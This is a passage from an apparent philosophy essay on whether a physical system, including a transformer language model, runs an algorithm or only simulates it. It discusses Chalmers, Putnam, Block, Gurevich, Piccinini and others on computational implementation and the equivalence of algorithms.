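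Chalmers discusses an extreme version of this case. Demons replace the neurons in a brain, then one demon replaces each pair of neighbouring demons, and so on until a single demon maintains the whole pattern with marks on paper. He admits that this is a convoluted way to implement a brain, but says that the brain's causal organization is still physically there.

Supporters of integrated information theory disagree. They identify consciousness with a structure of causes and effects among a system's physical parts. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) consider a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They argue that we should examine the computer's real components, such as its transistors, and suspect that the computer would divide into many small units with little integration, each operating at the speed of its clock. *What we are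 is more than what we do* (2021) makes a similar claim about computers running any software. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, on this theory, simulating recursion and integration on a serial computer doesn't reproduce the same causes and effects.

If "causal pattern" means the pattern among transistors, then a serial host usually doesn't preserve a parallel guest's pattern. But these are claims about consciousness, and *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that computers can perform complex functions without it. Kanai and Ma also cite Findlay and colleagues, who argue from the same theory that a computer can be fully equivalent in function to a system it simulates and still differ from it in consciousness. Someone who holds this theory can therefore say that the host runs the guest's algorithm.

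Other writers on digital consciousness consider which physical parts carry out a computation and how long those parts stay the same. Shiller uses the word "enbrains" for a circuit built specifically for SHA-256, a standard algorithm that turns data of any length into a short code. Each step has its own components in such a circuit, whereas a general-purpose computer uses the same hardware for different jobs. A forum post, *implementational considerations for digital consciousness*, similarly contrasts the fairly stable parts of a brain with computer memory, where the material behind a program's parts can change. Whatever their merits for consciousness, these conditions would be too strict for algorithms, because a pupil who wipes her slate after each column and works out the next one in the same place is still adding in columns.

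Egan (2012) argues that computational models in cognitive science typically don't satisfy Chalmers's notion of implementation, so his account can't be the foundation for that work as researchers practice it. If she is right, psychologists who say that the brain computes something often don't mean that it meets Chalmers's condition. His account would then explain less of science, but an interpreter could still meet the condition. When the original paper appeared, Chalmers said he was largely sympathetic to it "in broad outline if not in every detail", and he kept his further thoughts for a reply to his commentators, *The Varieties of Computation*.

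### When only the outputs match

Chalmers's argument applies only if the simulation preserves the causal pattern. He avoids basing it on behaviour, because a giant lookup table might behave like a person without having a mind.

A device can reproduce the outputs of Kanai and Ma's system without following its rules. If the system outputs x at every tick, starts with x and y both at 0, and receives the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, it outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, counting the starting value. A computer with one memory register for x and another for y can produce this sequence by following the two rules. A table that stores the right output for every possible series of inputs can produce it too, and so can a device that plays back a recording of this one run.

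If someone changes y from 1 to 0 after the first tick, the computer with registers outputs only zeros from then on, as the rules require. The table has no y to change, unless somebody builds one into it. The recording doesn't even respond to different inputs. The table and the recording imitate the system's output, but Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think either follows its rules.

Kanai and Ma also describe a circuit that has separate components for x and y at each tick, for a fixed number of ticks. It gives the right outputs over that period, but no single component represents y throughout. To hold y at 0 for the whole run, an engineer would have to change a row of components instead of one. Kanai and Ma conclude that the circuit lacks part of the original's causal organization, which may matter if consciousness requires loops.

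It seems to matter less for algorithms. Within its limit, the circuit works out every new x and y from the previous ones, just as a pupil might use a fresh sheet of paper for each column. This is relevant to language models because a standard transformer also uses each layer once per pass, so it would need to do the same work in several layers to repeat a step within that pass. If using new components for each repetition disqualified a system, such a transformer couldn't run a repeated step in one pass, however exactly its activations matched the algorithm's states.

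Ordinary software can also lose the pattern. Before running a program, many computers translate it with a compiler, which often simplifies it. Because the three-line program always gives the same digit, a good compiler could replace all three lines with "digit = 2" if nothing else used the sum or the carry. The programmer would still say that her program had run, and the output would be correct, but the machine would not have added 7 and 5 or worked out a carry during the run.

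## The view that it depends on whether the steps match

After a compiler has reduced the programmer's three lines to "digit = 2", the machine still runs those lines if only the output has to be right, but not if the carry has to occur along the way. Many philosophers and psychologists similarly think that "the model simulates column addition" leaves open whether the model performs column addition until the speaker says what has to match.

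### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Psychological Explanation* (1968), the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked when we can use a machine that behaves like a person to explain how the person produces that behavior. He distinguished weak equivalence, in which only the outputs match, from strong equivalence, in which the processes match too. Philosophers of science, including Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974), argued over the distinction in the following years, and cognitive scientists still use it.

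In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller defines strong equivalence in a way that resembles step-for-step simulation. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they have the same outputs, every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the transitions between states also match.

He applies it to an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might be calculating

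(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

where the product is 0 for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. But it might instead finish by adding (2n − n), which means that it doubles 6 to get 12, takes 6 away again and only then adds the result to 120. No input can separate the two procedures by their outputs. Flanagan would accept either formula as an explanation of what the computer does. Buller replies that they make incompatible claims about its intermediate states, since only one of them involves a 12.

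Buller seems right if the question is what happens inside the computer. But a programmer who found the 12 might say the computer was using the simpler formula with a pointless detour. She would agree with Buller about every state of the computer and disagree only about what counts as a different procedure.

### Timing and errors

When two systems produce the same outputs, it is hard to tell whether they used the same steps. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who wanted cognitive science to aim for strong equivalence, discussed this problem in *Computation and Cognition* (1984) and other works. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, covers three kinds of evidence about the steps: relative complexity, errors and intermediate states.

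Relative complexity is how much longer some problems take than others. Someone who adds by counting up from 27 needs more time for 27 + 35 than for 27 + 5, while someone who looks sums up in a table doesn't. Errors can reveal just as much about the method. A pupil who forgets the carry in 27 + 35 gets 52, one who loses count gets 61 or 63, and one who rounds 27 up to 30 and forgets to take the 3 away gets 65. One wrong answer is weak evidence, because someone who reads the wrong line of a table might also say 63, but a pattern of errors over many sums could distinguish the methods. Evidence about intermediate states includes what people report when they think aloud.

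Buller describes a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg in which response times seemed to distinguish two procedures with the same outputs. People saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. They could search their memory of the list and stop when they found the digit, or check the whole list regardless. If they stopped early, they should have answered faster when the digit came near the start. Sternberg found that people took longer with longer lists, but that the digit's position made no difference. They apparently checked the whole list, although this is less efficient.

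The inference could be wrong. *Cognitive Architectures*, a later chapter of Dawson's book, uses the same experiment to warn that researchers can infer different processes from the same results. For example, people might compare the digit with the whole list at once, but do so more slowly when the list is longer.

Buller argues more generally that timing can be evidence for one procedure over another only if each kind of computational step corresponds to a particular kind of brain event. If carrying a 1 could be a different kind of physical event on every occasion, nobody could say how long it should take.

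Timing is a poor guide to which procedure a transformer uses, because a standard transformer that answers immediately sends every sum through the same layers. It would take about as long to add 27 + 35, which needs a carry, as 22 + 31, whatever procedure it used. Its errors are better evidence. If its wrong answers on sums that need a carry were usually off by exactly ten, that would be some evidence that it handles carries separately.

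Pylyshyn also saw that strong equivalence requires a decision about which operations are basic, and cognitive scientists call a system's basic operations its architecture. One pupil may remember that 7 + 5 is 12, while another counts it out on her fingers, but both then write the 2 and carry the 1. They use the same procedure if adding two digits is a basic operation, but not if counting is more basic. Pylyshyn wanted principled criteria for what is basic in the human mind. For a transformer, the obvious candidates are the multiplications and additions that its hardware performs. No transformer carries a 1 at that level, but neither does a pupil at the level of single nerve cells.

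### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that produces the right outputs by the wrong procedure. It holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Since people can type only so many sentences in that time, the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which at least one side always says something sensible, perhaps by deciding each time what a particular person would say, and stores the list in the machine. When somebody types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types its next sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C, and so on.

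The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

Critics have objected that, on this view, any intelligence a machine showed would belong to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine in Block's example lacks intelligence because of something about its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, Block hasn't shown that intelligence depends on the procedure. The reply doesn't apply to algorithms, though, because an algorithm is a procedure.

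Block also claims only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour. He doesn't require any particular kind. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours, but Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. The claim that a model runs the column method is much stricter, since it excludes counting and rounding as well as tables. So a researcher could find that a model uses none of the methods people use and still have no reason to deny that it reasons.

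Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the person had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, a conversation could take 10⁶⁰ different paths in 20 turns. Similar arithmetic can rule out tables in real systems. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any existing network has weights. A network that correctly added nearly all of a large random sample of these pairs couldn't be reading the sums from a complete table. Its outputs would therefore show that it had some more compact procedure, though not which one.

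### Fitting a rule and using it

Philosophers of language had a similar argument about grammar. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammar books. The books contain different rules but allow the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Quine says that both sets of rules fit the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each set guides only the boys who learned it, because guiding requires the rules to play a part in causing the behaviour.

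Quine adds that a rule guides someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it. This condition is too strict for machines. A pocket calculator can't state anything, but its makers may well have built its circuits to carry out a particular method.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers had proposed something in between, in which native speakers follow rules that they can't state. Quine allowed that this was possible but asked what the evidence would be. One grammar might divide a sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is the real one won't help, he argued, because the linguists don't yet understand their own question. They would need evidence beyond which sentences speakers accept, such as which ways of transforming a sentence speakers accept.

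Gareth Evans offers an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He describes a language with ten names, such as one for John, and ten predicates, such as one meaning "is bald", which combine to make 100 sentences. A theory can give the meanings of these sentences with 100 axioms, one for each sentence, or with 21: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for what it means to combine them. Both sets of axioms give every sentence the same meaning, so anyone who understands the language fits both.

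Evans thought that a speaker might still be using only one of the lists of axioms. According to Wright's *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (1986), Evans takes a speaker's knowledge of the axioms to be a set of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. On his view, the right list depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions. If a single state lies behind a speaker's understanding of the word for John, damage to that state should make her stop understanding all ten sentences about John at once. If she relies on 100 separate axioms, she could stop understanding one of the ten and still understand the other nine. How she learns new sentences can provide similar evidence.

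Martin Davies developed the idea in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987), and used it to separate two lists that are more alike. One has a single axiom for combining names with predicates, and the other includes that information in each of the ten predicate axioms. Davies's test is how a speaker revises her understanding. If she changed how she combined names with "is bald", the change would spread to the other nine predicates with a shared axiom, but not with separate ones.

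Wright raised several objections to Evans's account, and Davies replied to them. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), a survey of the dispute, discusses arguments that tacit knowledge can't be a genuine belief about the axioms. This makes the account easier to apply to machines, because a machine could then use a rule without believing anything.

The brass adding machine has a lever that carries from the units to the tens. Of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, 4,500 need this carry. Removing the lever would make all 4,500 wrong and leave the other 5,500 right. Tearing one entry out of the book of sums would affect only that sum.

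A pattern of loss isn't conclusive, however, because the book would lose the same answers if the printer had put the 4,500 sums with a carry in their own chapter and someone tore it out. A change like Davies's is stronger evidence. If a mechanic adjusted the one lever that does the carrying so that it turned the tens wheel two places instead of one, all 4,500 answers would be ten too high. To get the same result from the book, someone would have to reprint 4,500 entries, because no part of the book does the carrying.

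### Two ways of finding a common divisor

These tests compare a system with a procedure, so they need a standard for when two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows that such a standard is hard to find. The greatest common divisor is the largest whole number that divides both, so for 48 and 18 it is 6.

Euclid himself subtracted. The rule is to take the smaller number from the larger and repeat until the two are equal:

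(48, 18) → (30, 18) → (12, 18) → (12, 6) → (6, 6)

This takes four subtractions. Most modern textbooks use remainders instead. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6, the last remainder before 0.

On this view, whether a machine that uses remainders runs the subtraction method depends partly on how it finds the remainders. The 12 and the 6 appear in both methods, but the 30 appears only in the subtractions. If the machine finds remainders by subtracting repeatedly, it also passes through 30, and differs from Euclid's method only at the end, where it goes on to 0 instead of stopping at two equal numbers. If it uses long division, it may never produce the 30. For 1,000,000 and 3, Euclid's method needs 333,335 subtractions, while the remainder method needs two divisions.

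Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, think that people can reasonably disagree about whether finding a greatest common divisor by subtraction and finding it by division with remainders are the same algorithm. Subtraction is slower, but a child who can't yet divide can do it. Still, most mathematicians call both methods "the Euclidean algorithm", and when asked to describe it, they usually give the version with remainders, although Euclid gave the one with subtraction.

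Another variant uses the distance to the nearest multiple, above or below. The nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, and 18 is a multiple of 6, so the calculation ends without reaching 12. People call this the Euclidean algorithm too. Blass and colleagues note that such a calculation may share only its first and last states with the usual one.

Matching numbers don't guarantee the same algorithm either. Blass and colleagues describe another method, which keeps the two original numbers and looks for a number that divides both. It starts with one of them as the candidate, and whenever dividing either original by the candidate leaves a remainder, that remainder becomes the new candidate. For 48 and 18, the candidates are 48, 18, 12 and 6, the same numbers that appear in Euclid's method with remainders, so someone who saw only this calculation could easily mistake one method for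 the other. For 21 and 13, the candidates after 13 are 8, 5 and 1, while Euclid's remainders are 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Blass and colleagues think the new method uses a different idea, though they acknowledge that others may disagree.

### Gurevich's thesis and its limits

The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, one of the three authors, had already proposed that an idealised kind of program, called an abstract state machine, can match any algorithm step for step at the algorithm's natural level of detail. In 2000, he proved this for algorithms that work in separate steps, do a limited amount of work in each step, and don't interact with anything else while they run. Each of these algorithms has a matching abstract state machine with the same states, starting states and moves from state to state. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) extends the approach to algorithms that send queries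 to their surroundings.

Blass and colleagues reject matching steps in this way as the standard for whether two algorithms are the same, because it is too strict. An algorithm that uses repeated subtraction and one that computes remainders fail it, because the first takes several steps where the second takes one. Even two programs that differ only in the name of a variable fail it.

The standard also ignores whatever happens within a step. Blass and colleagues describe a program that asks six yes-or-no questions from a tree of 63, using the earlier answers to choose each one. A second program looks up all 63 answers and then finds the matching case among 2⁶³ possibilities. If each program does all this in a single step, they have the same states and moves, so the standard counts them as equivalent. Blass and colleagues accept this result and say that anyone who cares about the difference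 should rewrite the programs so that their states record which questions they have asked.

The logician Richard Shore had asked for a formal definition that captures when two programs express the same algorithm, and Blass and colleagues argue that there isn't one. One reason is that the answer depends on what people want the algorithm for. A programmer with a small device may treat two programs as different because one needs more memory, while a mathematician who wants to use the algorithm in a proof may care only about the idea behind it. The answer can also depend on personal interests. If someone publishes a modified version of an algorithm, the original inventor is more likely to say that the two are really the same.

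Another reason holds even for one person with one purpose. If A is the same algorithm as B, and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing them into small stacks of about three to six, putting each stack in order by inserting one paper at a time, and then merging the sorted stacks in pairs. Slightly larger stacks hardly seem to make it a different algorithm. But if he kept enlarging the stacks, he would end up with a single stack and no merging, which is insertion sort. If he kept shrinking them, he would end up with stacks of one paper and do nothing but merge, which is mergesort. Computer scientists regard these as two different algorithms, although a series of seemingly trivial changes connects them.

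Other researchers have also been cautious about defining when two programs are the same algorithm. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Noson Yanofsky treats an algorithm as a group of programs that are essentially the same, but says that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision". *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines a precise relation for one simple kind of program, but offers it only as a reasonable approximation of algorithmic equivalence.

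A distinction can have clear cases even if its boundary is vague. There is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, but a truckload is a heap and three grains are not. Similarly, the exam papers don't show that insertion sort and mergesort are the same, and Euclid's methods give no reason to doubt that counting up from 27 differs from adding in columns.

The examples show that the question of whether a machine runs an algorithm needs a stated level of detail. The level has to specify which intermediate values must occur, how they must depend on one another, and how much may happen within a single step. It can't be so coarse that the whole calculation counts as one step, because then every procedure with the right outputs would count as running the algorithm, including the book of sums. If the required steps are the remainders 12, 6 and 0, a machine can take them whether it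 divides by repeated subtraction or by long division. If the 30 must occur as well, long division may fail. For column addition, a sensible level would require each column's carry to affect the next column, but would leave open how the machine adds two digits. People choose the level, but whether a machine meets it depends on how the machine works.

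## What it takes for a physical system to perform a computation

Choosing a level of detail determines which steps a machine must take, but not which of its physical states count as those steps. Someone who says that a pocket calculator carries a 1 is treating some voltage as the carried 1, and needs a reason for picking that voltage. Searle needs such a reason when he says that machines run programs, and so does Chalmers when he says that simulating a computation can be enough for performing it.

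The mathematical theory of computation can't settle which physical systems compute. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, compares it with number theory, which can't be used to count the clouds in the sky until somebody decides what counts as one cloud. Similarly, computer scientists can prove what an automaton (an abstract machine with states and rules for moving between them) can do, but their theorems don't establish whether a particular lump of metal is one. Philosophers have tried to say what else is needed, and many start from the same simple condition.

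### The simple mapping account

On the simple mapping account, a physical system performs a computation if its physical states map onto the computation's states so that the two sequences match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun, from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, goes through the same sequence if it feeds its output back into itself, so on this account the rock performs the gate's computation.

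Hilary Putnam, who had proposed an early version of the account himself, turned this kind of trick into a general argument in 1988. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, goes through it with a machine that has two states, A and B, and moves from A to B to A to B. Take any rock and divide some stretch of time into four intervals. The rock's exact physical state includes what all its particles are doing, and Putnam argues that outside influences keep it from ever returning to exactly the same state. So the rock passes through four ranges of states, r1, r2, r3 and r4, that don't overlap. Now let A be the state of being in r1 or r3, and B the state of being in r2 or r4:

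| Interval | Rock | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A |
| 2 | r2 | B |
| 3 | r3 | A |
| 4 | r4 | B |

The rock has gone from A to B to A to B, so it has performed the machine's computation. The method works for any finite automaton without inputs, because a person can list the states the automaton would go through and assign the rock's ranges to them in order.

Putnam's states, such as "r1 or r3", can't be dismissed as unphysical just because they contain an "or". Sprevak points out that uncontroversial states can also group together quite different arrangements. A rock can have the same electric charge in countless ways, and a computer may store the same thing as signals in different places at different times.

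In 1990, Searle similarly claimed that the molecules in his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, and Searle thinks some pattern in their motion is bound to match the program's. According to Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, Searle asserted this without proof, and Jack Copeland later proved a version of it, though Copeland rejects the simple mapping account.

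If these triviality arguments succeed, the simple mapping account implies that every object runs every algorithm, much as Searle said of his stomach. It would then never be true that a model *only* simulates an algorithm. People on both sides of the argument about language models therefore need a stricter account of what it takes to run one.

### Transitions that would happen anyway

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock happened to do during those few minutes. For the rock to run the machine, it must also be true that if the rock were in state A, it would go into state B. The same must hold for every transition in the machine's table, including those from states that never came up. The warming rock fails this test because it might well cool down if someone put it at temperature T in the evening. The sun, rather than the rock's being at T, caused the change to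 T+1.

His definition covers machines that take inputs and give outputs. Each rule of such a machine has the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that a machine in state S with input I goes into state S′ and gives output O′. A physical system performs the machine's computation if some mapping f from the system's states, inputs and outputs to the machine's meets this condition for every rule: being in any state that f maps to S and getting any input that f maps to I reliably causes the system to go into a state that f maps to S′ and give an output that f maps to O′.

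Chalmers first thought that the demand for reliable transitions would defeat the triviality arguments. In 1996 he showed that it doesn't, at least for machines without inputs. His construction, which Sprevak explains, needs only an object with a clock and a dial. The clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and the dial is any part that stays where someone sets it. Suppose that a machine has three states, with the rules A → B, B → A and C → A. If it starts in A, it never reaches C. The following mapping still gives C a place:

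| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

With the dial at 1, the object goes through the machine's actual run. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have started in C and gone to A, as the machine's rules require. The transitions are all reliable because the clock is reliable. Chalmers notes that anyone can add both the clock and the dial by putting a wristwatch inside the object.

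Requiring the right kind of inputs and outputs helps a little. A wall doesn't take key presses or display numerals, so it can't be a calculator. But Chalmers found that if a system has a dial and something that records its inputs, such as a tape recorder, it performs the computation of every finite automaton with the same inputs and outputs. For the question about algorithms, this is nearly as bad as the original problem. A device that looked up sums in a table and recorded what people typed would count as running the column method just by giving the same answers.

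### Separate parts

Chalmers's solution uses what he calls combinatorial-state automata. Each state is a list of values, and rules specify how each new value depends on the old ones. An automaton for column addition might have one entry for the current digit and another for the carry. To perform the automaton's computation, a physical system must have a separate part for each entry, and Chalmers suggests that each part should normally be a distinct region of space.

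He estimates how unlikely a system is to meet this condition by accident. If the list has 1,000 entries with ten possible values each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Each must lead to the right one out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ successors, so the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would qualify is less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). Even for one step of column addition, results picked at random would all be right only about once in 10²⁶⁰ attempts, because each of the 200 combinations of digits and carry has 20 possible results (a digit from 0 to 9, with or without a carry).

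These odds are less reassuring than they look, because they apply to a mapping chosen before looking at the system. Putnam chooses his mapping afterwards, to fit what the rock did. He can also choose from an enormous number of mappings, so a tiny chance of each one working doesn't show that none will. Ruling out his mappings therefore depends mostly on the requirement of separate parts, which limits which mappings are allowed.

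Sprevak argues that nobody has said clearly enough what the requirement means. On paper, automata whose states have parts differ only in notation from those whose states do not. Using the values in a list as exponents of prime numbers turns the list into a single number. A state with digit 2 and carry 1, for example, becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12, and factoring the number always recovers the list. So if Putnam's trick works for automata whose states have no parts, something physical has to stop it from working for those whose states do.

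He argues that distinct regions of space are neither necessary nor sufficient. They aren't necessary because a machine could store two values in the same place as vibrations of different frequencies, much as radio stations share the air. To see why they aren't sufficient, suppose that someone marks out as many neighbouring regions in a wall as the automaton has entries. By Putnam's argument, each region goes through any series of values we choose, and whatever happens at the borders between regions can count as the inputs and outputs that connect them. The wall then performs the computation, even though every entry has its own region.

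This last argument seems incomplete. Sprevak says it is not hard to add reliable transitions that would also have held in other circumstances, but he doesn't show how. For column addition, a change in the region for the carry would have to produce the right change in the region for the next digit, whatever the other digits were, and it is far from obvious that a wall contains such regions. Still, he is right that Chalmers needs to explain what makes two parts independent. Sprevak thinks the requirement is basically correct and that the explanation will involve what the parts represent.

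Sprevak has another objection, which concerns algorithms more directly. Chalmers says that his automata, whose states are lists, can describe any other kind of computing machine, including Turing machines. To get from square 1 of its tape to square 15,000, a Turing machine has to move past all the squares between them. In Chalmers's automata, any entry in the list can depend directly on any other. A programmer could write rules that imitate the movement along the tape, but the slowness would then come from those rules, whereas in a Turing machine it comes from how the machine is built. Sprevak concludes that the translation preserves what a Turing machine computes but loses part of how it works, so it establishes only weak equivalence, and Chalmers needs strong equivalence.

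### Mechanisms with a purpose

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation starts from machinery rather than abstract automata. In the 2015 version, which Maley discusses, a computing system is a mechanism, a set of parts organised so that their activities produce some result. Its purpose, in the sense that the heart's purpose is to pump blood, must be to process what Piccinini calls medium-independent vehicles. A vehicle is a physical variable, such as the voltage in a wire, or one of its values. It is medium-independent if the rule for processing it depends only on certain differences, such as that between a high and a low voltage. A calculator's circuits would therefore work in the same way if an engineer rebuilt them out of different materials that preserved those differences.

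Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, explains how such an account excludes Putnam's rock. The account requires that researchers can identify a mechanism's parts by studying its physical make-up, without first knowing what they do in the computation. The brass adding machine passes this test, because a mechanic who had never heard of addition could find its wheels and lever. But nobody who studied the rock would find a part that corresponds to "r1 or r3". The only reason to group those states together is that the machine's run has an A in the first and third places.

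He also thinks that a description of a computing system should explain how it breaks down. He imagines a Turing machine of steel and rubber that changes T to F and F to T on a paper tape, with a head so worn that it tears the paper. One could predict the tear from a blueprint of the machine but not from the abstract rules. For the same reason, he treats emulators differently from the machines they emulate. His example is a Linux laptop emulating an old Macintosh running an ancient version of WordPerfect. The laptop's emulator can break down, whereas a real Macintosh contains no emulator. He still says that the laptop executes a Macintosh program, but he insists that a proper account of how it does so has to mention the emulator.

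Maley objects that far too many systems meet Piccinini's conditions. A cylinder lock opens only if the ridges on the key have the right heights in the right order. The lock is a mechanism with a purpose, and its rule depends on the heights of the ridges, not on the key's colour or temperature. It therefore processes medium-independent vehicles and should count as a computing system. Similar reasoning applies to lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and bicycle gears, although Piccinini wants his account to exclude things that obviously don't compute.

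Piccinini could instead say that vehicles are medium-independent only when the rule is abstract by definition, as the rules of a Turing machine are. That would exclude the lock, but Maley points out that it would also exclude brains, because neurons don't come with definitions of the rules they follow. The criterion is also hard to apply to a trained network, because engineers define the multiplications and additions it performs, but nobody defines the procedure it learns for doing sums.

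Whether locks compute, however, may not matter much for deciding which algorithm a system runs. A lock that "computes" whether a key fits has no digits and no carry, so counting it as a computer doesn't imply that it runs the column method. Maley's objection is more serious for people who want to know what separates computers from everything else.

### Representation and use

Maley's own solution is to require representation. His example is a differential gear, which lets the wheels on opposite sides of a car turn at different speeds in a bend. Engineers also used this kind of gear to do arithmetic in mechanical computers, where its rotations stood for the values of variables. The gear itself is the same in both cases, but Maley thinks it computes only in the second, because only there do its rotations represent something.

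Shagrir (2022) gives the fullest recent defence of this semantic view in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. He holds that a computing system must implement some formal structure, that some of its physical quantities must represent things outside that structure, and that the system must preserve relations among the things it represents. For example, when someone enters 27 and 35 into a calculator, the resulting states lead to a state that represents their sum, 62. Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that what a system computes can't depend on its particular material, and with Piccinini that this independence isn't enough for computation. But he doubts that the further requirement is purpose. In his view, rocks, stomachs and hurricanes don't compute because nothing in them represents anything.

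Chalmers has other reasons for leaving meaning out besides his example of Turing machines whose symbols mean nothing. He wants to use computation to explain minds, and he thinks meaning is too poorly understood to serve as a foundation. He adds that when engineers make sure a computer runs the right program, they check that its mechanisms have the right causal organisation and ignore what its states mean. Maley denies that a machine computes if its symbols mean nothing. He thinks a person who turned meaningless strings of marks into other meaningless strings wouldn't be computing, because there would be nothing that she was computing, and he sees no reason to treat a machine differently.

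Someone who accepts a semantic account can grant that a machine takes every step of the column method and still deny that it computes a sum, as in Dretske's argument about calculators. A critic who says that a language model "only simulates" addition could mean this, but she would then have to argue about what the model's internal states represent. Finding every digit and carry in the right place would not refute her.

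Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, gives interpretation a more practical role. She argues that scientists start with a system that can evidently do something, such as add or see edges, and propose a computation to explain how. They never start with a computation and then look for objects that perform it. Since rocks and walls show no such abilities, their supposed computations explain nothing. She doesn't claim to prove that rocks have no unintended computations in them.

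Egan also thinks that how finely we should examine a device depends on who or what uses it. She imagines a rock in which tiny quantum-level changes miraculously match the addition function exactly. People couldn't use the rock to add because they couldn't detect those changes, though God could. For a mechanism inside a brain, the users are the other processes that depend on its results, and these presumably don't respond to quantum-level changes either. The same idea gives a sensible test for a neural network. If some pattern in an early layer is supposed to be the carried 1, the later layers should respond to it.

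### Restricting the mapping itself

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini return to mappings and try to repair them directly. On their robust mapping account, a system's physical states must carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they map onto. Putnam's rock seems to fail this requirement because its states carry too much. If the rock is in r1, we can tell that the run has just begun and that three more intervals are to come, but from the machine's state A we can tell only that B is next. The extra information comes from whoever drew up the mapping, who had to work out the machine's run in advance and label the rock's states to match.

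One difficulty is that the exact physical state of a real calculator also carries extra information. The calculator might be slightly warmer after a long calculation than after a short one. Presumably the mapping should ignore the warmth and start from the voltages, but then someone has to say which physical states to start from and why. Sprevak put a similar question to Chalmers about independent parts.

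### Computation in the eye of the beholder

Schweizer thinks the search for a stricter account is a mistake. He keeps the simple mapping account and concludes that computation isn't a real feature of physical systems. In his view, a system computes only relative to an interpretation that people choose because it is useful to them. Even the 0s and 1s in a digital computer are idealisations, since the voltages vary continuously and engineers decide which ranges count as 0 and 1. A computer differs from a stone in that people can read off an answer they didn't already know. To treat a stone as a computer, they have to work out the whole computation first and then map the stone's states onto it.

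This view is stronger than the example of the wall suggests, because Schweizer has arguments against the stricter accounts. In one of them, he works through a small Turing machine by hand. The machine adds 1 to a number, and he sketches the tape at every step. None of the sketches causes the next. He draws each one because he understands the rules and decides to follow them, and nobody knows what physically happens in his brain when he does. Yet the series of sketches is plainly a correct computation. He compares it with chess, where a move is legal or illegal whichever hand the player uses.

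But the sketches do affect one another, through the person who draws them. If someone changed a 0 to a 1 while Schweizer was looking away, his next sketch would normally be different. A defender of Chalmers can say that the person and the paper together perform the computation, and that the finished page is only a record of it. Schweizer rejects this distinction, since he also counts the copy he typed into his article as performing the same computation. It is then hard to see how he could distinguish working out a sum from copying one out of a textbook.

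Schweizer also argues that nobody can say how many unused inputs a system would have to handle correctly. A calculator with room for six digits can't add a million and a million, and no physical device can handle every possible number. If the calculator still counts as adding, he sees no principled reason to exclude a device that gets only ten sums right, or one. He adds that Mark Bishop extended Putnam's trick in 2009 to cover any finite set of inputs chosen in advance. The lack of a sharp line is a fairly weak objection, because we can specify the range of inputs over which a machine computes something. As Egan notes, people already restrict what a hand calculator computes to what fits on its display. Bishop's result is more troubling, but it too depends on a mapping that someone draws up after working out all the answers.

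### Quus

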